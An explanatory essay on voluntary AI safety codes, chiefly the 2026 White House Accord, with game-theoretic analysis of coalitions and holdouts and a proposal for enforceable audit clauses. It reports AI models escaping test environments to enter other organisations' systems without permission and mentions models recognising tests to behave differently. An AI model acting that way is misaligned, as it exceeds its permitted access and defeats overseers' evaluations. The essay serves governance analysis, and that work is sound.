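# Industry-wide AI safety codes: agreeing on standards and bringing reluctant developers in

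## What an AI safety code is, and what developers have signed so far

An AI safety code is a written set of safety requirements that several competing AI companies agree to follow. A code might require its signatories to test each new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, or to show the test results to an outside inspector before release. The companies that join a code are its members, and together they form a coalition. A developer that could join but stays out, or signs only part of the code, is a holdout. Most of the debate about codes concerns frontier developers, the few companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability.

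The case for a code starts with free riding, which means benefiting from the safety or public trust that others create without sharing the burden. Suppose one developer holds a model back for two months of testing while a rival releases on schedule. If the testing makes the public more willing to trust AI products, both companies gain customers, but only the first paid for tests and lost two months of sales. If the rival's model then causes an accident, the careful company shares the bad press. A code is an attempt to make all competitors take on the burden at the same time, so that caution no longer puts a company at a disadvantage. Every holdout weakens the code, because a holdout can benefit from the trust that members build and pick up the customers they lose while they test.

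People use the word "code" loosely and often confuse codes with other documents. A law binds companies whether or not they agree to it, and a state enforces it. One example is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that how California implements the act will matter well beyond the state. A code applies only to the companies that sign it, but its members can amend it without waiting for a legislature. The European Union's Code of Practice is part code and part law. Companies choose whether to sign it, but commitments such as the record-keeping described in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* are linked to legal duties.

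A technical standard specifies how to do or measure something, but not who must do it. One example is AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), which auditors have begun to offer together with a conventional security examination and quarterly retesting. A company can get the certificate even if none of its rivals do. If a code required every member to hold the certificate, the standard would become part of the code.

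The closest thing to a safety code is the safety framework, a policy in which one company publishes which risks it tests for and what it will do about them. Companies began publishing these in September 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Lawmakers have started to build frameworks into reporting requirements, so their content matters more than it used to. But each company writes its own framework and can change it without a competitor's consent, so a company that follows its framework fully may still do much less than a competitor does. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) uses 65 weighted criteria to assess what twelve frameworks commit each company to do.

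### Earlier and parallel pledges

Developers have been signing joint pledges since the Biden White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), which included rewards for outsiders who report unsafe behaviour in a model and ways of marking AI-generated sound and video. Four developers also founded an industry body that year, the Frontier Model Forum.

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. METR counted twelve companies that had published one by March 2025.

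On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France presented the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety, to governments and companies. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), nine states and nine companies signed, and the developers among them promised to disclose their models' known risks and to build in ways to shut a model down, including during training. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, instead counted six states and ten companies, and reported that Google, Meta, the United States and China had not signed. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak.

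The Dumfries House Principles followed at the start of December. The Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit, drafted the ten principles after King Charles III invited developers and others to a meeting in Scotland. The signatories, who include Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, pledge to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design". It is unclear whether this pledge binds them to anything, as LaCasse noted in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

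### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord) is the closest thing to a shared code that the big American developers have signed, and it is more specific than the Dumfries principles. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" here just means AI. President Donald Trump prefers the term, and on the day of the signing he ordered federal agencies to use it. Some accounts call the Accord the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

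It followed a summer in which Anthropic reported that its Claude models had, in four cases, reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta also disclosed testing incidents that summer.

One of the companies, Meta, supplied the text, according to *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign* (Stan, 2026), which draws on reports in Semafor and Politico. The week before the signing, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, sat next to the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and the idea came out of their conversation. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and circulated a draft before Trump's lunch for technology executives on 29 September 2026. Huang gathered support among the guests.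 Politico's five sources described Zuckerberg as the chief architect, and two of them said that Huang and administration officials had helped to shape the wording. Meta declined to comment. It is normal for an industry to draft its own code, but this draft went from dinner conversation to signature within days, which is not enough time for six rivals to agree on test methods or risk limits.

Six companies signed. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. OpenAI's signature came from its president, Greg Brockman, rather than its chief executive, Sam Altman. (The White House's December statement has SpaceX where the September reports have xAI; Musk heads both.)

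The substance fits on one page. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls and audits that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers want) during training and deployment. These cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and companies should also make sure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
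2. An internal team that checks whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and whether the company fixes the problems that come up.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator, meaning a person or body outside the company, that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that hears from everyone involved (the staff who operate the controls, the internal checkers and the outside auditor) and sees to it that the company fixes what they find.

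This resembles financial reporting in a listed company, where managers run the controls, internal auditors check them, an outside firm checks them again and a board committee reads the results. The structure is sensible, but financial auditors have accounting rules to audit against, and the Accord has no equivalent. The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) quotes the Accord's phrase "operating as intended", and each company decides for itself what it intends. A developer with a low standard for cyber misuse would pass if its controls met that standard, while a stricter developer that narrowly missed its own demanding target would fail.

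The rules for the external auditor are just as unsettled. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord does not specify who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls under review, or agree on a scope so narrow that it excludes the major risks. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and stands to gain from stricter rules about who may perform them, but the Accord does leave these questions open.

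The signatories also promised to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for AI safety. This could matter more than the four layers, because it is the only part of the Accord through which the companies could agree on something exact enough to test. They accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the Accord's measures into laws or regulations, and committed to the measures regardless.

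The Accord has no sanctions, which are the penalties a code can impose on members that break its rules, from a private warning to expulsion. It creates no new legal duties, and Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. Trump himself called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing".

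### Who stayed out

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch at which the others agreed the Accord, but neither company signed it. Being holdouts does not make them careless, and a wish for lighter rules seems a poor explanation in Microsoft's case. In *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), a policy paper from December, Microsoft argued that governments should test the most advanced models before release and that the law should require this testing, which is a good deal more than the Accord asks for.

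The three 2026 pledges (the Accord, the Paris Call and the Dumfries principles) have different signatories. Anthropic and OpenAI signed all three, Google signed all but the Paris Call, and Microsoft signed all but the Accord. Only the Dumfries principles, the vaguest of the three, have all four companies as signatories. Three pledges are too few to prove that a pledge must be vague to attract many signatories, but they do show that a developer can publicly say it has signed a safety pledge without having accepted the same terms as its main rivals.

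### The dates agreed in December

For two months the Accord had no timetable. On 3 December 2026 the six companies met the government's AI task force, whose creation Ruberry (2026) had reported in *Trump unveils AI task force*, and agreed on dates. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. The White House said the companies also "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by the same day to review compliance, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

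This is modest progress, since on 1 January it will make sense to ask each of the six for the name of its auditor. But the deadlines cover hiring people, announcing plans and holding a meeting, and a company can do all three on time without making any model safer. The standards due in January are "internal", so there may be six different sets, and the board meeting is only a goal. As of 6 December, the pledges were still voluntary, and Stan found no date by which the auditors must finish their work. LaCasse calls the deadlines binding but adds that the repercussions for missing them, if any, are unknown.

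The external auditor's role is also unclear. The September text has the auditor assess whether a company's controls work, but the December statement has the companies hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", which sounds broader because it could mean examining the models themselves. The difference may just be hasty drafting. The companies' contracts with their auditors will determine what the auditors check.

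### What the people involved think it achieves

Zuckerberg and Amodei both called the Accord "a start", though they probably want different things to come next. Zuckerberg told reporters that it was never meant to be the only thing the companies do, and described it as "an accord that the whole industry could come to". That description emphasizes breadth, and a text that every company can sign quickly will not require much of them. Amodei, the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development, spoke after the meeting of "very real risks" and said that how to deal with them was still under discussion. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the matter as more or less settled. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Sacks declared the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety thanks to Trump's leadership.

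Outside observers were also divided. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considered the document in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but said other questions were still unanswered. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

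The Accord is more fairly described as "a start." Sacks is right that six companies have signed up to a responsibility, which is more than most of them had done jointly on outside audits before. But accepting responsibility usually means that someone can hold you to it, and nobody can yet hold these companies to theirs. The table compares the Accord, including its December dates, with the parts that a working code needs.

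| Part of a code | What the Accord has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Training and deployment of frontier models; cyber, biological and chemical risks; models that hack into systems | Microsoft, Amazon and every developer outside the United States |
| Measurable requirement | Controls that operate "as intended"; minimum internal standards | A shared level of safety that all six must reach |
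| Checker | An internal team, an external auditor and a board committee | Rules on who may audit and what counts as independent |
| Deadline | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027, for setting things up | A date for the auditors to finish |
| Sanction | None; "morally binding" only | Any stated cost for breaking a promise or missing a date |
| Way in for new members | Zuckerberg's hope that the whole industry could join | An announced procedure or conditions for joining |

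## Working out how many developers must join

The Accord has six members, and Microsoft and Amazon stayed out. Whether six is enough depends on how much a company loses by being cautious and on how the companies outside respond. Economists worked out much of the theory decades ago for price cartels and environmental treaties. Most of it applies to AI developers, though a few of its assumptions are badly wrong for them.

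### Why one careful company is not enough

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30%.

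If μ is 1, a team that chooses complete safety scores at most 0, while a team that takes no precautions scores at least 0. The careful team therefore loses, and the world still gets the careless team's AI.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the safety level that all the teams settle on when nobody knows how capable anyone is. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. How much it values that depends on its "enmity" e, which runs from 0 (it doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster). But with n teams, it would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The two effects balance when safety equals μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. With μ and e both at 1, the chance is 50% for two teams and 83% for six. Halving the enmity lowers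 the six-team figure to 67%. The model has a single winner and a single moment of danger, so these figures aren't forecasts, but they show why more racers and more hostility make it harder for teams to be careful. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could agree to take more care than the race would otherwise allow.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes the same trap as a collective action problem. All the companies would be better off if they all took care, but each expects to gain by cutting corners. Drug companies also profit from reaching the market first, but they generally don't race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and customers have made safety failures expensive. Their argument assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage,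 but they concede that it may not, because a latecomer can copy the leader's research.

Anthropic has dropped one of its own commitments on these grounds. Its earlier safety framework committed it to reducing its models' risk to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports a second reason. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a dangerous capability triggered burdensome measures or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it.

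Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or removed promises to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The argument that a company can't pause alone is convenient for companies that want to keep going, but employees who want a slowdown make it too. In the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, they blamed "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

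Rivals can sometimes hold back without a code. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that each choose how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. The result depends on how that risk compares with two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. If the risk is below the lower cutoff, the firms cannot sustain restraint. If it is above the upper cutoff, restraint is an equilibrium (a situation in which neither firm gains by changing course alone) and permanent racing is not. Between the cutoffs, either can happen.

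In one of their illustrations, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The risk is 0.9, which falls in that middle range. A leading firm that slows down for a while as its rival keeps racing earns 0.340 per unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.345 if it races from the outset. Two evenly matched firms that both slow down for a while would earn 0.400 each. Neither firm will slow down alone, even though both would earn more if they slowed down together.

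*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that firms may race however large the shared catastrophe is, if they would lose enough by coming second. By contrast, *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is not in a developer's own interest once it accounts for the risks and the chance of provoking its opponents to race. If so, better information could persuade some holdouts to join.

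Holden Karnofsky doubts that most developers want to slow down. He works at Anthropic and is married to its president, so he has a large stake in the argument that the company should keep competing. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, he said that too many players either don't believe in the risks or don't care about them. He said these players would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out, and would find it easier to hire. He expects progress would slow only slightly even if everyone who shares his worries left the field.

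Karnofsky's case for a coalition therefore relies more on pressure than on goodwill. In his view, cautious developers should stay at the frontier, make safety measures cheap enough for rivals to copy, and use their reputation for responsibility to attract recruits, so that careless competitors have to improve or lose staff. As more companies accept the same standards, a newcomer that refuses them looks worse to employees and investors. A coalition with most of the industry's resources could also use its own AI systems to detect and counter dangerous ones built by others. He still thinks risk will stay high until governments make everyone follow the same rules.

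Karnofsky's description of the industry is slightly out of date. Fudenberg and Koh note that by September 2026, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had all voiced support after Dario Amodei called for slower development. But support is easy to voice, and some developers surely still fit the description. A coalition has to plan for companies that would slow down if others did and for companies that wouldn't.

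### When a coalition holds together

d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, studied firms that agree to sell less so that the price rises. Firms outside the cartel sell at the same high price without holding back, so they earn more than the members do. The economist George Stigler had noticed the same thing about mergers, whose promoter can expect from every firm "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation".

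A coalition is stable when no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. d'Aspremont and colleagues proved that a stable cartel always exists among a limited number of identical firms. When a firm leaves a stable cartel, the price falls far enough to cancel whatever the firm hoped to gain. The cartel may be small, however. In their worked example, it has three members whenever the industry has four or more firms.

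Treaties between countries pose a similar problem, because no outside body can enforce them. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, used two models of self-enforcing treaties and found that such treaties achieve little when many countries share a resource. A voluntary safety code has the same problem until a government enforces it.

In an invented example, six identical labs are deciding whether to comply with the code. Each lab that complies loses 10 but gives every lab, including itself, a benefit of 3. No lab would comply alone, because it would lose 10 and gain only 3.

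| Labs that comply | Each member nets | Each holdout gets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 6 | 8 | no holdouts |

A code with four members is stable. If one member leaves, the other three would each get 9 for the 10 they pay, so they stop complying and everyone ends up with 0. Each member therefore stays, because staying nets it 2. A holdout stays out because it already gets 12 and would net only 5 as the fifth member.

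A code with five or six members is not stable. If one of six labs leaves, the other five still benefit overall, so they can continue without it. The lab that leaves saves 10 and loses only the 3 that its own compliance brought it, so it gains 7. To get and keep all six labs, the member benefits plus the pressure on outsiders must be worth at least 7 to each lab. For example, members might get services worth 4, while holdouts lose contracts worth 3. William Nordhaus's proposal for climate clubs, whose members would put tariffs on outsiders' goods, follows the same logic. A lab that puts no value on safety, like the ones Karnofsky describes, doesn't count the 3 as a benefit, so it would need the full 10 to join.

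The coalition stops growing once its members come out ahead without anyone else joining, so its size doesn't depend on there being six labs. With sixty labs, four would still form a stable coalition and the other fifty-six would benefit without complying, which is the kind of result Barrett found. Raising the benefit doesn't enlarge the coalition either. If each complier gave every lab 6 instead of 3, two members would be enough to come out ahead, and only two would join.

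### How much risk the holdouts leave

That example counts benefits to the labs, but the public cares more about the chance of a disaster. In a second invented example, six labs each have a 2% chance per year of causing a disaster, independently of one another. The chance that all six get through the year safely is 0.98^6, or 88.6%, so the chance of at least one disaster is 11.4%. Joining the code cuts a lab's yearly chance to 0.5%.

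| Members | Total yearly risk if holdouts stay at 2% | Total yearly risk if holdouts reach 5% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4% | not applicable |
| 4 | 5.9% | 11.5% |
| 5 | 4.4% | 7.4% |
| 6 | 3.0% | 3.0% |

With four members, the code nearly halves the total risk if the two holdouts carry on as before. If they speed up and reach 5% each, the total is 11.5%, slightly worse than with no code. With a fifth member, only one holdout is left, and if it speeds up in the same way the total is 7.4%, still well below the level with no code.

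Holdouts might speed up because a cautious leader gives them a chance to overtake it, or because impatient customers come to them. Or they might slow down if the members stop pushing the pace. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger among AI developers, so the 5% is only a warning. The 0.5% is optimistic too, since members may give up some of their added safety to go faster. Anyone designing a code should at least ask how the holdouts will respond before counting the members' improvements as a gain.

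### Promises that depend on other companies

A lab that complies before the others takes a risk. Suppose that three of the six labs have said they will comply, but only if a fourth joins. If the fourth lab joins and the other three keep their word, it gains 2 overall. If all three break their word, it loses 10 and gains 3, for a net loss of 7. If it stays out, it gets 0. Joining is therefore worthwhile only if the fourth lab is more than about 78% sure that the other three will keep their word.

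Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation more likely. This calculation includes two of them, trust that others will cooperate and a small loss if they don't. The other three are a larger gain when everyone cooperates, a smaller gain from exploiting other people's restraint, and a larger loss when everyone cuts corners.

A conditional promise ("we will if they will") removes most of the risk of signing. A company's duties begin only when enough others have signed, so it loses nothing by signing early. Even a lab that distrusts its competitors can safely sign, as long as somebody can check that they comply once the duties begin.

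Developers have made promises of this kind. OpenAI said in 2018 that if a safety-conscious project came close to building human-level general AI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". This has no clear trigger, because OpenAI would decide for itself which projects were safety-conscious and when one was close enough. Anthropic now has "competitor-contingent commitments", under which it aims to follow its recommendations for the whole industry where it can be confident that "other relevant AI developers are doing the same". This is more useful than OpenAI's promise, since several companies could adopt matching versions. But those companies would have to agree on who is "relevant" and what evidence would make each of them confident before a rival could rely on it.

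*Coordinated Pausing* proposes a more exact trigger. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses some work, and the other developers hear about the failure and pause related work too. They then study the capability, take precautions, and resume only when they have met certain safety thresholds. In the mildest version, all of this is voluntary and depends on public pressure. Reporting a failed test honestly no longer puts a company at a disadvantage, because its rivals pause too. But every developer also has a reason to hope that nobody finds anything, so someone independent would need to oversee the tests.

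A conditional code also has to state how many signatures bring it into force. In the six-lab example, a trigger of three is too low, because each member would lose 1. Four is the lowest number at which members gain, but every lab would rather be one of the two left outside. A trigger of six looks ideal in theory, because each lab knows that its refusal would cancel the code, so it signs and gains 8 rather than refusing and getting 0.

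With a trigger of six, the threat to drop the code if one lab refuses is hard to believe. If five labs have signed and the sixth refuses, the five can still net 5 each by going ahead without it, and the sixth knows it. Barrett faced the same difficulty with treaties, and one of his two models allows only agreements that are "renegotiation-proof", meaning the parties would not be tempted to waive the agreed punishment when the time came. A trigger of six also lets any lab that doesn't care about safety veto the code.

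A threshold of five is probably best for these six labs. It guarantees each member 5 instead of 2, lets the code take effect even if one lab refuses, and leaves the members only one holdout to bring in. The most burdensome requirements could wait until the sixth lab signs.

### A small strict code or a broad weak one

A less demanding code attracts more members. In *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021) found that when countries cooperate only partially, the coalition can be large and can grow over time. Those drafting an AI safety code would have to decide how much safety to give up for the extra members.

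In the risk example, the strict code cuts a member's yearly risk from 2% to 0.5%, but only four of the six labs sign it, which leaves a total yearly risk of 5.9%. Suppose a weaker code only halves each lab's risk, to 1%, but all six labs sign it. The total is again 5.9%, but the weaker code is the safer choice because it leaves no holdouts who might speed up.

This holds only if the weak code halves the risk. In the first example, any measure that costs a lab less than the 3 it gets back is worth taking alone. All six labs would sign a code made up of such measures, but it would change nothing because they would have taken those measures anyway. The Accord may be such a code, because its December deadlines only cover setting things up, and several of the companies already had safety frameworks and outside testers. Its six signatures are therefore weak evidence that six companies would accept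 a costly requirement.

A coalition can also combine the two, with a broad code that every developer can accept and a stricter one for companies willing to go further. The broad code would keep reluctant developers involved, and they could see from the strict one how burdensome the harder requirements are in practice. But if companies that follow only the broad code get the same public credit as those that follow the strict one, they would have little reason to adopt the strict one.

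### Where real developers differ from the six labs

Real developers differ in size, so counting signatures can mislead. Suppose that one leading lab's compliance is worth 8 to every lab and each of the other five's is worth only 2, while complying still costs 10. If the leader and two others complied, each would net 2. If the five smaller labs complied without the leader, they would only break even. A sensible trigger would therefore name the companies that must sign, or set a share of frontier computing power that members must together control. An article on the economics site VoxEU made a similar argument about climate, saying that countries should negotiate with only the twenty or so largest emitters and that emissions would fall even if those talks split into two or three competing treaties. This is mildly encouraging for an industry with three overlapping pledges, provided that each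 pledge requires something of its members.

Size also affects how much a company loses by joining. A developer with a comfortable lead can spend two months on testing more easily than one whose rival is a week behind, and the fixed cost of audits may be too much for a small developer. A code that puts the same burden of 10 on every company will drive away some that it could have kept on easier terms.

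In the examples, every lab can see what the others do, but real developers keep their most advanced models to themselves for months. Fudenberg and Koh added a delay between building a model and releasing it, and found that a longer delay makes restraint harder to sustain, because a lab that cheats can build up a bigger lead before its rival finds out. In their middle range of risk, restraint lasts only if the delay is short enough.

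Armstrong and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. In their race, with two teams and μ and e both at 1, the chance of disaster is 50% when nobody knows how capable anyone is, and 67% when everyone knows. But *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* found that knowledge can raise or lower the danger, because rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, while rivals who learn that they are close cut corners. Armstrong's teams also choose their safety level only once, so learning that a rival is close can only push them to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other over time, so they can react to cheating if they see a rival's progress. Members of a code are more like Fudenberg and Koh's firms, which is an argument for letting an inspector see their unreleased models, even if they don't show them to each other.

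New companies can also enter the race. Axios reported that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are closing the gap with American ones. If all six labs in the risk example comply and a seventh appears with a 2% yearly risk, the total rises from 3.0% to 4.9%, or to 7.8% if the newcomer's risk is 5%. Even a coalition that had recruited every existing developer would then have to recruit the newcomer, so it would help to have terms of entry ready.

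## Writing requirements that a company can be shown to have broken

Nobody can hold new or founding members to terms that are too vague to break. The voluntary commitments that the Biden White House obtained from AI companies in 2023 had this weakness, and researchers have since tried to work out whether the companies kept them.

### What vague promises led to

Fifteen companies signed the commitments in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point if it had published enough to show that it had done what it promised. The whole team then settled any disagreements.

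The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%), Microsoft (73.3%), and Amazon and Meta (66.7% each). Nvidia scored 50.0% and Apple 13.3%. Scores on individual indicators varied even more.

| What the company promised | Companies credited, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report its models' capabilities | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
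| Share information with government | 2 |
| Empower its trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Companies did best on promises that were easy to keep. They scored well on reporting what their models can do, which is also advertising, and all 16 earned the point for joining a forum because they belonged to the same government-run consortium. Fourteen got full credit for marking AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they made no such models. But 11 scored zero on protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model, which a thief could copy and run), and the average score was 17%.

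A company that scored zero may still have kept its commitment. It may have guarded its weights well and had good reasons to keep the details private. For anyone drafting a code, the disagreement between the two researchers matters more. Both had studied the commitments closely, and they initially agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores. In the remaining cases, almost a quarter, they disagreed about whether a company had shown that it kept a commitment. Wang and colleagues attributed much of this to ambiguous wording, along with uneven documentation. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

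The study had no precisely worded commitments to compare these with, so it doesn't show whether better wording would have changed what companies did. Its advice to drafters still seems right: state the goal and the evidence that would show it has been met, aim each commitment at the companies it suits, and make signatories report what they have done, perhaps after six months. The Accord falls short on the first point, and also on the second, since Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, signed the same text as OpenAI.

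### Rewriting a clause of the Accord

Under the Accord, companies must "implement robust internal controls" to monitor their models "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", and to ensure that the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (quoted in Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the Accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

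An enforceable requirement has to include answers to seven questions. The list below applies these questions to the hacking part of the clause, which is the easiest to test. The wording in italics is an example with invented numbers, and no company has agreed to any of it.

1. Which models does it cover? The clause refers only to "their models". *This rule covers every model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and every model derived from one, whether or not the company plans to release it.*
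2. What triggers it? The clause applies "during training and deployment", which is all the time and so at no particular moment. *The company tests the model before anyone outside the training team uses it, before public release, and after any update that gives it new tools or network access.*
3. What must the company do? The clause asks for "robust" controls. *The company runs the model 3,000 times on a shared set of tasks, inside a sealed network with decoy systems that the model has no permission to enter. The model passes if it enters none of them.*
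4. What evidence shows that it was done? The clause names none. *The company keeps complete logs of every run for three years, with a digital fingerprint of the exact model version, and gives the external auditor direct access to them.*
5. By when? The clause has no date. *The auditor receives the logs at least ten working days before release.*
6. Who decides? Under the clause, the company judges its own controls. *The auditor decides whether the model passed. A company that disagrees can ask for a second auditor, whose decision is final.*
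7. What follows a failure? Nothing in the clause. *A model that fails stays off the internet until it passes a new round of tests, and the company tells the other members within three days.*

The word "robust" doesn't specify how often a model may fail, and the number of test runs needed depends on that rate. Suppose a model breaks into a forbidden system once in every 1,000 tasks on average. The chance that it gets through 3,000 runs without doing so is 0.999^3000, or about 5%, so a clean result is good evidence that the true rate is lower. With only 300 runs, a clean result would be equally good evidence only that the rate is below one in 100. Even a rate of one in 1,000 would mean about a thousand break-ins a day for a model that handles a million similar tasks daily, although the test tasks would presumably be more tempting than ordinary work. The members have to choose an acceptable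 rate and write it down, which some of them will find uncomfortable.

Under the rewritten rule, a company is in breach if it skips the test, withholds the logs, or releases a model that failed. Failing the test is not itself a breach, because if it were, companies would look for easy tests. Anthropic's old framework created a similar problem by giving the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous capability.

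Drafters can also write the auditor's instructions next to the rule, as the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, does in its *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers*. Under these guidelines, auditors check whether the company's policy calls for a new audit after updates, retraining or a change in how people use the model. They also check that records of past audits exist and document what the company did about the findings.

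### Rules about process, test results and outcomes

Keeping logs is a process requirement, passing the decoy test is a requirement on results, and never breaking into a real system would be a requirement on outcomes. A code needs all three kinds because each fails in a different way.

Process rules are the easiest to check, since an auditor can see whether a document exists and when someone signed it. But a company can follow every step and still use a weak test. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July provides for an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether the company followed its main procedures. It states that this review will not focus on "substantive outcomes", so a company with dangerous models could pass. Process rules do have one lasting advantage, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*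 (2025). Testing a model gives the most direct view of its dangerous capabilities, but audits of a company's systems and governance cover more and stay useful for longer, because the risks increasingly depend on how the organisation works.

Requirements on test results are closer to what the public cares about, but their value depends on the quality of the tests. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly and easily. It can therefore no longer argue strongly that a model is low-risk, but passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high. The company supported a lengthy laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Models may also learn to recognise tests and behave differently in them.

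Outcome requirements avoid that problem, and they are hard to game. The Accord comes close to having one. If it prohibited models from entering other people's systems without permission, Anthropic's four incidents in the summer of 2026 would have been clear breaches. Instead it calls for controls meant to prevent such entry, and a company whose model breaks in can say that it had those controls. But evidence of a bad outcome comes only after the harm, which is far too late for a biological weapon, and a careless company may be lucky for years. Penalties for outcomes also give companies a reason to hide accidents. A code could require members to report bad outcomes and retest the model, and penalize them only for concealment.

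### Thresholds that move, and rules that soften

A fixed threshold, such as an amount of computing power, is easy to check. EU law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and California's SB 53 uses 10^26. But developers keep getting more out of the same computing power. If efficiency triples every year, after two years a developer can match a model trained exactly at the threshold with a ninth of the computing power, and the rule won't apply to the new model.

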